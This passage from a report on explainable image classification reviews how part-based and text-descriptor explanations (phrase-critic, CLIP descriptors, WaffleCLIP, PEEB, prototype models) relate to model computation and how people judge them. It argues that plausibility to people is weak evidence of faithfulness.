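DARPA's explainability programme funded a follow-up. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that a generator may learn to mention a common attribute "without even looking at the image". Their remedy is to generate many sentences and choose one that fits:

1. The 2016 generator produces 100 sentences for the picture.
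2. A simple program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak".
3. A separate model, trained on other labelled pictures, finds the best-matching box for each phrase and gives the match a score.
4. A network called the phrase-critic combines the phrases, boxes and scores into one relevance score, S, for the sentence.
5. The system discards sentences that the generator considers improbable, which are often ungrammatical, and picks the one with the highest S from the rest.

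To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues took correct sentences and changed some of the attributes, for example from "red head" to "black head". The loss for each pair is:

L = max(0, S_wrong − S_right + 1)

It reaches 0 once the correct sentence scores at least 1 point higher than the altered one.

People then checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 test pictures. They found every phrase correct in 61.97% of the sentences chosen by the critic, compared with 52.10% when the system chose by fluency alone. The paper's running text gives 59.67% and 51.49%. One incorrect sentence described a red beak on a bird that had a black beak and was holding a red fruit.

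The critic can also help explain why a picture does not belong to another class. The system takes the phrases that describe a similar-looking bird of the other species and finds the one that fits the picture worst. For a crested auklet, it reports that the bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill.

All of this makes the sentences describe the bird more accurately, but not more faithful to the classifier's computation, because the critic never tests what the classifier depended on. Hendricks and colleagues accept this limit and call their sentences rationalizations.

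### Classification by description

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, closed the gap between the words and the decision by computing the class from the words. They used CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and measures how similar any picture is to any phrase. The usual way to classify with CLIP is to compare the picture with the name of each class and choose the closest. Menon and Vondrick instead asked GPT-3, a language model, which visual features distinguish each class in a photo. Its answers are class descriptors, such as "long tail" or "clawed hands and feet" for a lemur. The score of class c for picture x is the average over its descriptors:

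s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) × Σ φ(d, x), for all d in D(c)

D(c) is the list of descriptors for the class, |D(c)| is the number of descriptors in it, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between a descriptor and the picture. The class with the highest score wins, and the individual similarities serve as the explanation. For a photograph of a cat, the values might be as follows (all invented):

| Phrase | Similarity |
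|---|---|
| cat, which has whiskers | 0.27 |
| cat, which has claws | 0.24 |
| cat, which has fur | 0.27 |
| dog, which has a wet nose | 0.24 |
| dog, which has floppy ears | 0.20 |
| dog, which has fur | 0.25 |

The averages are 0.26 for cat and 0.23 for dog, so the answer is "cat", and the explanation lists whiskers and fur as the best matches. Unlike the sentences from the bird system, these similarities determine the answer. Menon and Vondrick write that a user can know a picture got the label "tiger" "because the model saw its stripes rather than its tail".

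However, every phrase contains the class name. Menon and Vondrick kept it because descriptors are relative, and a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. In the table, the two phrases about fur differ only in the class name, yet they have different similarities. If CLIP gave "cat" alone 0.25 and "dog" alone 0.22, the names would account for the whole lead of 0.03, but whiskers would still be listed as a reason for it. CLIP also compares each phrase with the whole picture, so a high similarity for "whiskers" doesn't mean that the evidence came from the whiskers.

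The descriptors can be wrong. For the scooter class "Vespa", GPT-3 described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. For jackfruit, it listed taste and smell, which an image can't show. CLIP can also misread a correct descriptor. For example, it matched "large, stocky cat", a descriptor for jaguars, particularly well with stock photos.

The best evidence that descriptors can help CLIP identify objects comes from names it could not have learnt. Menon and Vondrick added five pictures each of the game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Both became famous after CLIP's training. With descriptors, all five pictures of each were among the ten best matches, while the names alone found none of the Wordle pictures and almost none of the ship. The test used only ten pictures of these subjects, and it provides little evidence about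 cats, whose name CLIP had learnt well.

### Random words in place of descriptors

Menon and Vondrick reported that descriptors raised accuracy on ImageNet from 58.46% to 62.97% with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gain comes from CLIP using what the descriptors mean. They first put CLIP's usual prompt, "A photo of a", in front of the class name both with and without descriptors. The gain on ImageNet shrank from 4.5 points to 1.1.

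They then replaced the descriptors with nonsense in a method called WaffleCLIP. It compares the picture with phrases such as "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". Some phrases use random characters and others use random words such as "foot loud". The method averages 30 such phrases for each class. The table shows results for ViT-B/32 on eight datasets, two of which consist of animals. Oxford Pets contains photographs of cat and dog breeds.

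| What follows the class name | Average of eight datasets | CUB | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% | 51.28% | 85.06% |
| Descriptors of the class | 58.56% | 52.47% | 86.54% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 52.38% | 85.70% |
| The same random descriptors for every class | 58.16% | 52.64% | 87.04% |
| Another class's descriptors | 55.03% | 52.52% | 86.28% |

On average, nonsense helped exactly as much as real descriptors. With two other versions of CLIP, real descriptors did better by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging. CLIP's numerical representation of a class name varies slightly and arbitrarily with the wording around it. Averaging over many wordings evens out this variation, even when the extra words are meaningless.

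WaffleCLIP also shows that the breakdown of the score proves little. Its class score is an average over phrases, like Menon and Vondrick's, so a program could also print its breakdown as an explanation. That explanation would include "foot loud", which is not a believable reason, even though its contribution to the score is calculated in the same way as that of "whiskers".

In the last row of the table, each class was given the descriptors of another class. This lowered average accuracy below that of the plain prompt, so the meaning of the phrases does affect CLIP's classifications. Accuracy barely changed on birds and pets. Most of the drop came from other datasets, such as satellite photographs, where accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63%. This is probably because a swapped list of bird descriptors still describes a bird, while a swapped list in a more varied dataset may describe something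 else. The details in the descriptors seem to have contributed almost nothing to telling one bird or cat breed from another.

Roth and colleagues also found that real descriptors change the answer for many more pictures than random ones do, some for the better and some for the worse, and they describe the two effects as structurally different. A version of WaffleCLIP that also included a general word such as "bird" or "food" averaged 59.47% accuracy, and adding real descriptors raised this to 60.21%. On birds, though, accuracy fell slightly, from 52.83% to 52.77%. So real descriptors do affect individual decisions, but a gain in accuracy is not evidence that CLIP found the named part.

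These experiments used versions of CLIP from 2021, and newer models might make better use of the phrases. The SUB test of 2025 gives some reason to doubt this, since CLIP and similar models picked the altered attribute of a bird less than half the time.

### Removing the class name

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, measured the influence of the name directly. They kept Menon and Vondrick's descriptors for the CUB birds but replaced the common names with scientific ones, so that "Painted Bunting" became "Passerina ciris". Accuracy fell from 53.78% to 7.66%. They also tried removing the names, and swapping each descriptor for one from an arbitrary species:

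| Classifier | Correct descriptors | Swapped descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick's, with names | 53.78% | 52.88% |
| Menon and Vondrick's, without names | 5.89% | 0.59% |
| PEEB, without names | 64.33% | 0.88% |

Random guessing would give 0.5% accuracy. When class names were included, wrong descriptors lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. In one example, a blue jay kept its correct label when the phrases described a turtle dove, and the label's probability fell only from 0.0059 to 0.0058. The explanation for "Blue Jay" then included "pinkish or reddish legs and feet". Without names, accuracy was still about ten times as high with the correct descriptors as with the swapped ones, so the correct descriptors gave CLIP some useful information. The test without names may slightly understate the descriptors' value, because a phrase like "long tail" means less when the animal is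 not named. But it clearly shows that most of the accuracy came from the names.

Pham and colleagues' own classifier, PEEB, has no class names to fall back on. It uses 12 bird parts, and GPT-4, a later language model, wrote a phrase about each part for every species. PEEB searches the picture for the feature that best matches each part's name, such as "beak". It then compares that feature with the species' phrase for the same part and adds up the results:

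logit(c) = Σ_p v_p · t_c,p

Here v_p is the feature, a list of numbers, for part p in the picture, and t_c,p is the list for the phrase that describes part p in class c. The dot multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the products. The model learned to match parts with phrases by training on about 290,000 pictures of nearly 11,000 species.

A user can change PEEB's answer by editing a phrase. PEEB misclassified an eastern bluebird, a species missing from its list of classes, as an indigo bunting. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's 12 phrases to make a new class and changed two of them, describing the throat as "rusty" and the wings as "blue with black tips". The throat's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the wings' from 0.57 to 0.74, which adds 0.30 to the logit and should multiply the odds by about 1.35. The probabilities they report, 0.0331 for the bunting and 0.0445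 for the bluebird, have almost exactly that ratio, so the explanation matches the computation on the text side.

The separation between parts is less secure on the image side, because PEEB's features come from a vision transformer that has processed the whole picture. Information about one part may therefore leak into the features for another. Swapping phrases cannot reveal this leakage; detecting it would require an isolation test like the one by Tomczyk and colleagues.

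Pham and colleagues also checked GPT-4's phrases for 20 species and found that an average of 45% did not fit the bird. PEEB may still classify well with false phrases, because it trained on other photographs of the CUB species paired with these same phrases. It can then learn to match a phrase about the beak to whatever that species' beak looks like. In a test that kept some species out of training, accuracy was 80.78% on the species in training and 41.74% on the others, so PEEB can use descriptions of species it was not trained on, though much less well. Correcting some phrases raised accuracy by 10 points for the species they described, which also suggests that the phrases' meaning matters.

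Pham and colleagues built a version of PEEB for dogs with six parts: head, ears, muzzle, body, legs and tail. Whiskers and claws are not included. In their example, the answer is "Alaskan Malamute" and the listed reasons include ears that are "long, silky, and set low", although malamutes have short, upright ears. Either GPT-4's phrase or the labelling of the example must be wrong. PEEB also scores hidden parts, so it could count a dog's tail as evidence in a photograph that doesn't show one.

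### Animals with an extra leg

The chatbots most people now use can name the animal in a picture and describe its parts. They are vision-language models too, but they generate answers instead of comparing phrases. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these models' descriptions of a part depend on the picture or on what they have learnt about the animal.

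Researchers used an image generator to make pictures of 23 kinds of bird with three legs and 68 kinds of mammal with five. They kept only pictures in which people could clearly see the extra leg. They then asked five leading models of the time how many legs the animal had, using neutral wording that did not name the animal.

| Model | Correct count on altered animals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.52% |
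| o3 | 0.92% |
| o4-mini | 0.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.00% |

The five models' average accuracy at counting the legs of the altered animals was 2.12%. All five had answered every question correctly in a check with unaltered pictures. Of the wrong answers on the altered animals, 94% gave the usual number of legs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

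As with the altered birds in SUB, only unusual pictures can show whether a model used the image or recalled what is typical of the animal. A correct count of a normal animal's parts is therefore no evidence that the model counted them.

Vo and colleagues ran the same kind of test on six other subjects, including logos, flags and chessboards, and the average accuracy over all seven was 17.05%. Removing the background raised it to 38.14%. They suggest that the background helps the models recognise the familiar subject, which makes the familiar answer more likely. When they wrote the subject's name into the picture, accuracy dropped by a further 2 to 6 points. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the picture, helped very little.

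Vo and colleagues tested whether the extra leg was too hard for the models to detect by examining LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model whose internal features they could access. They trained a simple classifier on those features to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. It was right 95.26% of the time with features from the part of the model that processes the picture, and 89.08% with features from the last layer of the part that generates text. The model's own answers were right 49.71% of the time, about chance, and almost all of them were "four". Information about the fifth leg therefore reached the last layer but had hardly any effect on the answer.

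This is one small model, and its features may contain something simpler than a count. The image generator that edited the five-legged animals may have left traces that the simple classifier learned to recognise, like the compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird pictures. A control with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which have no such traces, gave 99.42% with the early features. This shows that the model can represent a count of five, but not that it did so for the legs.

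The questions were also about counting, not about justifying a classification. But a model that reports two legs on a three-legged chicken could easily cite "two legs" as a reason for calling it a chicken, and that explanation would be wrong about the picture as well as the computation.

Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, did similarly badly. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, and the old figures may not apply to the new models. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when *CounterCount* examined how prior knowledge biases the way vision-language models count attributes.

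## What people make of part explanations

"Because it has whiskers" sounds like a reason partly because people give similar reasons themselves. *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) compared the attributes people list for broad groups such as "animal", everyday kinds such as "bird" and narrow kinds such as "robin", counting only attributes that at least a third of participants wrote down. For plants and animals, parts made up 25% of the attributes for broad groups, 70% for everyday kinds and 46% for narrow kinds. For everyday kinds, people also named parts early, with 71% of them in the first half of their lists.

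Tversky and Hemenway point out that a part's name often describes both appearance and function. A handle, for example, has a certain shape and is for grasping. Parts also distinguish everyday kinds well. Across 20 kinds of animal, a typical part belonged to 2.5 kinds, while a typical attribute of another sort belonged to 4. Narrow kinds mostly share their parts, so people add a detail, as in "red petals". About 34% of the parts listed for narrow kinds had such a detail, compared with 10% for everyday kinds. This matters for user studies because most of them use the bird species in CUB. Every species there has a beak, so only a more detailed description, such as "it has a black bill", could be a reason for choosing one species over another.

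Murphy (1991) set out a rival account, in which everyday kinds stand out because they are informative and distinctive, and parts merely happen to correlate with those qualities. If so, "whiskers" appeals to people as a reason because having whiskers usually distinguishes cats from other things, and any other distinctive attribute would work just as well.

On either account, the lists do not show how people recognise anything. Participants left out much that they knew. They wrote "trunk" for a tree but not for a pine, although people agree, when asked, that pines have trunks. Tversky and Hemenway conclude that people try to be informative and relevant. A person who says "because it has whiskers" may therefore be choosing what is worth telling a listener rather than recalling how they recognised the cat.

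### Parts in human recognition

*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) proposes that people use parts to recognise objects. In this theory, the visual system finds the edges in an image and divides the object where its outline bends sharply inwards. It matches each piece to one of at most 36 simple solids, such as a cylinder or a wedge, and compares their arrangement with those of remembered objects. The arrangement matters because the same cylinder and curved handle make a cup if the handle is on the side and a pail if it is on top.

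Biederman estimated that two solids can join in 57.6 distinguishable ways on average, which allows about 75,000 two-part objects (36 × 36 × 57.6). A third solid raises this to 154 million. He estimated that a person knows at most 30,000 objects, so two or three parts should usually be enough to identify one. In his main test, 48 people named line drawings shown for a tenth of a second. Some objects needed six or nine parts to look complete, but people correctly named nearly 90% of these objects from three or four parts.

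Biederman acknowledges that none of these experiments tested his particular set of 36 solids. His theory also gives colour and texture only a secondary role, so fur would contribute little to recognising a cat. An ordinary ResNet-50 mostly followed texture when Geirhos and colleagues showed it images whose texture and shape conflicted. A reader who takes "it has whiskers and claws" to mean that the network recognised a cat by assembling its parts may be attributing a human method to the network.

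### An explanation copied from a person

Some designers deliberately copy human explanations. *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, by Wan, Wang and Chen, begins with a figure in which a person explains that an animal is a cat because of its pointed ears, curly whiskers, fluffy paws and bushy tail, and adds, "These usually appear on a cat." Wan and colleagues write that explanations like this inspired their model, SPANet. The added remark is about cats in general, so even the human example mixes what is in the picture with what is typical.

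SPANet classifies images much as ProtoPNet does, by matching regions with prototypes, and uses an adapted version of CLIP to attach a phrase to each prototype. For one parakeet auklet, the explanation lists "black nape" with a contribution of 4.044 and "white belly" with 3.254. Descriptions of the birds help to train the network, but the attached phrases are not used to compute the class score, so replacing "black nape" with "black beak" would leave the 4.044 unchanged. Wan and colleagues show some phrases attached to the wrong place, such as "blue forehead" on a patch outside the forehead.

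They then asked 15 people, from ordinary users to experts, to click the most convincing of three explanations, or none. Without phrases, participants chose SPANet's explanation in 33% of cases and ProtoPNet's in 36%. With simple phrases such as "color: black", SPANet's share rose to 43%. In a further test, the phrases also named parts, sometimes wrongly, and satisfaction with SPANet fell by about 10 points. So participants noticed when a phrase did not fit the bird, but they had no way to tell whether a phrase that did fit also described the model's computation.

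### Accepting explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used more objective measures than preference. It recruited 950 people through Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class, so guessing would give 25%. The experimenters hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. The table gives the results on CUB.

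| Method | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Correct class picked from four, model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations helped them somewhat in spotting errors, since they accepted right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the difference was only 3 points. When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct class from four options in 26.4% of cases with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

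Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour what one already believes. However, no group saw predictions without explanations. They omitted that comparison because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation gives people nothing to judge. But such a group would have shown how often people accept a prediction by default, and without it the study cannot show how much of the acceptance the explanations caused.

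An explanation that persuades people to accept a wrong answer may still be faithful. The classifier may really have mistaken one wing for another, and an accurate account of that mistake could be convincing. Faithful explanations can also be hard to read. BagNet had the best mean score on FunnyBirds, and its heat maps show directly which class has the most evidence. Yet participants identified the class it had chosen in only 50.4% of cases when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, apparently because the maps for the most likely classes looked too similar to tell apart.

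### Patches that should look alike

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on people seeing why one patch resembles another. In *HIVE*, participants' similarity ratings correlated at 0.06 with ProtoTree's own scores and showed no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that people interpret rating scales differently and that ProtoPNet's rectangles can cover more than the region that matched. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the strongest part of each similarity map, and asked participants for simple choices instead of ratings.

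They tested six prototype models on birds, cars and seven animal classes, including domestic cats. Workers on Mechanical Turk first chose which of two prototypes was a better reason for the class, with "both" and "none" as options. They then compared two pairs of patches, each made up of a prototype and its matched region, and chose the pair in which both patches showed the same thing, with the same options. The first two columns come from 1,304 and 1,984 such comparisons, which also included a method that is not a classifier.

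| Model | Prototype accepted as a reason | Prototype and match look alike | Model's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes as reasons, but they saw the claimed resemblance less than half the time. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier can still work well because it only needs each picture to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes, even if the closest prototype is far away. A TesNet with only seven prototypes, one per class, was about 88% accurate on the animals, although its prototypes looked very little like their matches.

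The scores in the last column are much higher, but the task was easier than it sounds. Participants saw the ten best-matching prototypes for a picture, each with a class number and a relative confidence, and guessed which class the model had chosen. They could do this by comparing the numbers, without looking at the patches. Davoodi and colleagues also included only pictures for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. The 96% score therefore shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum when ten prototypes suffice, but it is little evidence that they know what the prototypes respond to.

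### A pilot study with isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study with 33 people to test whether isolated parts help users. They followed the *HIVE* method on CUB, with four candidate classes for each picture.

| Method | Correct class picked | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer, with isolated parts | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
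| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |

IsoPartFormer came first on both measures, and its users showed the largest difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. Tomczyk and colleagues report only one significant difference, between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02), and they don't make clear which measure it refers to.

Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 99, which suggests that each person gave three answers per method. IsoPartFormer's lead over ProtoViT would then be 51 correct answers to 46. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from about −9 to +19 points. The interval for its lead over Grad-CAM would be −1 to +27, and over PDiscoFormer +5 to +32. A study would need about 1,500 answers per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. The pilot therefore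 gives fair evidence that people predicted IsoPartFormer better than PDiscoFormer, but almost none that they predicted it better than ProtoViT.

Even a clear lead would not show that isolation caused it, because the four methods also differ in their classifiers and in the form of their explanations. Among the other methods, PDiscoFormer was more faithful than ProtoViT, in that its stated contributions better predicted the effect of removing a region, but people predicted ProtoViT's answers correctly more often. With so few participants, that difference could be chance.

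### How selection can favour plausibility

These studies bear on a general argument that human-looking parts can mislead:

1. People judge an explanation by how well it fits the reasons they would give themselves.
2. Developers choose and improve explanation methods by that judgement.
3. An explanation can fit people's reasons equally well whether or not the classifier used the named parts.
4. Developers who choose this way therefore get more plausible explanations, and more faithful ones only to the extent that the two go together.

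The evidence for the first premise is suggestive. Adding phrases made SPANet's explanations more popular, and two bird watchers slightly preferred a fixed sentence about a species to one based only on the photograph. Davoodi and colleagues asked workers to imagine somebody saying "This is an image of a bird" because of the marked part. Those instructions assume the premise, so the results can't show whether people would use that standard unprompted. In *HIVE*, participants accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones without knowing the class names, which gives some reason to think that people respond to more than familiarity.

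The second premise is true of much of the field. Kim and colleagues write that researchers often argue for a method by showing a few example explanations. Tomczyk and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test explanations with people, so the people judging the explanations are often the designers themselves. Developers also have an incentive to please users. Participants in *HIVE* wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it to one with explanations in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points in a high-risk one. But the premise is not true of everyone, since developers also select for accuracy, and in some work from 2026 they select for measured faithfulness.

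I find the third premise the hardest to dispute. When the experimenters in the isolation audit covered a region, most of the evidence that prototype models had attributed to it remained. A user could not have learned this from the printed explanation.

How much harm follows depends on the correlation, r, between plausibility and faithfulness among the methods that developers choose from. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, and both are measured in standard deviations, then:

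expected gain in faithfulness = r × gain in plausibility

The most plausible of ten methods will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average plausibility. If the correlation r between plausibility and faithfulness is 0.2, choosing that method gains 0.3 standard deviations of faithfulness. The choice gains nothing if r is 0 and makes explanations less faithful if r is negative.

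Nobody seems to have measured r for part explanations, and the available hints conflict. On FunnyBirds, PIP-Net's prototypes were the easiest to name, but its explanations were among the least faithful. But people accepted TesNet's prototypes most often, and TesNet also did best when Sacha and colleagues tested whether pixels outside the box could change a prototype's score. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust plausibility as evidence, but it does not show that plausible explanations are usually unfaithful.

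### Two replies

A defender of part explanations can reply that an explanation nobody understands is useless, however faithful it is. No user will read the similarities of all 2,000 ProtoPNet prototypes, and BagNet's results show that the problem is real. This is a good reason to require understandable explanations, but developers still need to check that they are faithful. They could first discard the methods that fail a removal test and then let people choose among the rest.

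Simplifying an explanation can also change its content. ProtoTree's bird classification tree has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in trials, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. For ProtoPNet, they left out most technical details and focused on the matches between patches. These were sensible choices for a user study, but the results don't show that people would understand the full explanations.

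The other reply, which defends training on human parts, is that a familiar list of parts can also be accurate if the classifier has to use those parts. Human preferences would even be useful in that case, because developers who rejected a model for relying on the wrong part would change the classifier as well as its explanation. If a separate generator writes the sentences, the same preferences change only the sentences.

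I think this reply is right about such a model, but users cannot tell from the explanation whether they have one, because a prototype model with leakage also adds up terms for regions and shows recognisable patches. The developer has to demonstrate that the terms depend on the parts.

### Measurements that separate the cases

The three invented cat classifiers from the beginning of this report all print the same explanation, but system A isolates each part, system B has leakage, and system C looks up a stored explanation. These differences show which measurements could distinguish a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible.

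| Measurement | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing people find the explanation | Same | Same | Same |
| The label people guess from it | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Fall in the margin on covering the whiskers (1.2 claimed) | 1.2 | 0.1 | Unrelated to the claim |
| Explanation after scrambling the classifier's weights | Changes | Changes | Stays the same if the label does |

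The user studies mostly measured the items in the first two rows, which cannot distinguish the systems. Predicting the model's answer is a particularly weak test for system C, because anyone who knows the stored sentences could guess the label every time.

Resetting a model's weights to random values reveals the fault in system C but not the one in system B. Tomczyk and colleagues ran this test on IsoPartFormer, randomizing its prototypes and then its last layers as well. The correlation between the old and new contributions fell to zero on birds and aircraft, so the explanations did depend on what the model had learned. To detect a fault like system B's, an experimenter has to cover, isolate or replace the part and compare the effect on the model's output with the credit the explanation gives that part.

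User studies could include the same comparison. Participants would read an explanation, predict how far the "cat" score will drop when the whiskers are covered, and be graded on how close they come to the actual drop. They need to predict the score rather than the label because systems A and B both still answer "cat". A second group would make the same predictions without explanations, to show how much people can guess from what they know about cats. Some pictures should show animals for which such prior knowledge gives the wrong answer, like the blue jay with a yellow crown in SUB.

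IsoPartFormer makes it easy to test isolation by itself, because it also has a less faithful version with full attention between parts. An experimenter could show enough people explanations from both versions in the same layout and collect their ratings and predictions. If the ratings were equal but the predictions were better with isolation, people would be benefiting from faithfulness without being able to see it. Higher ratings for the isolated version would suggest that people can partly see faithfulness, and that choosing by human judgement is safer than the argument about selection implies.
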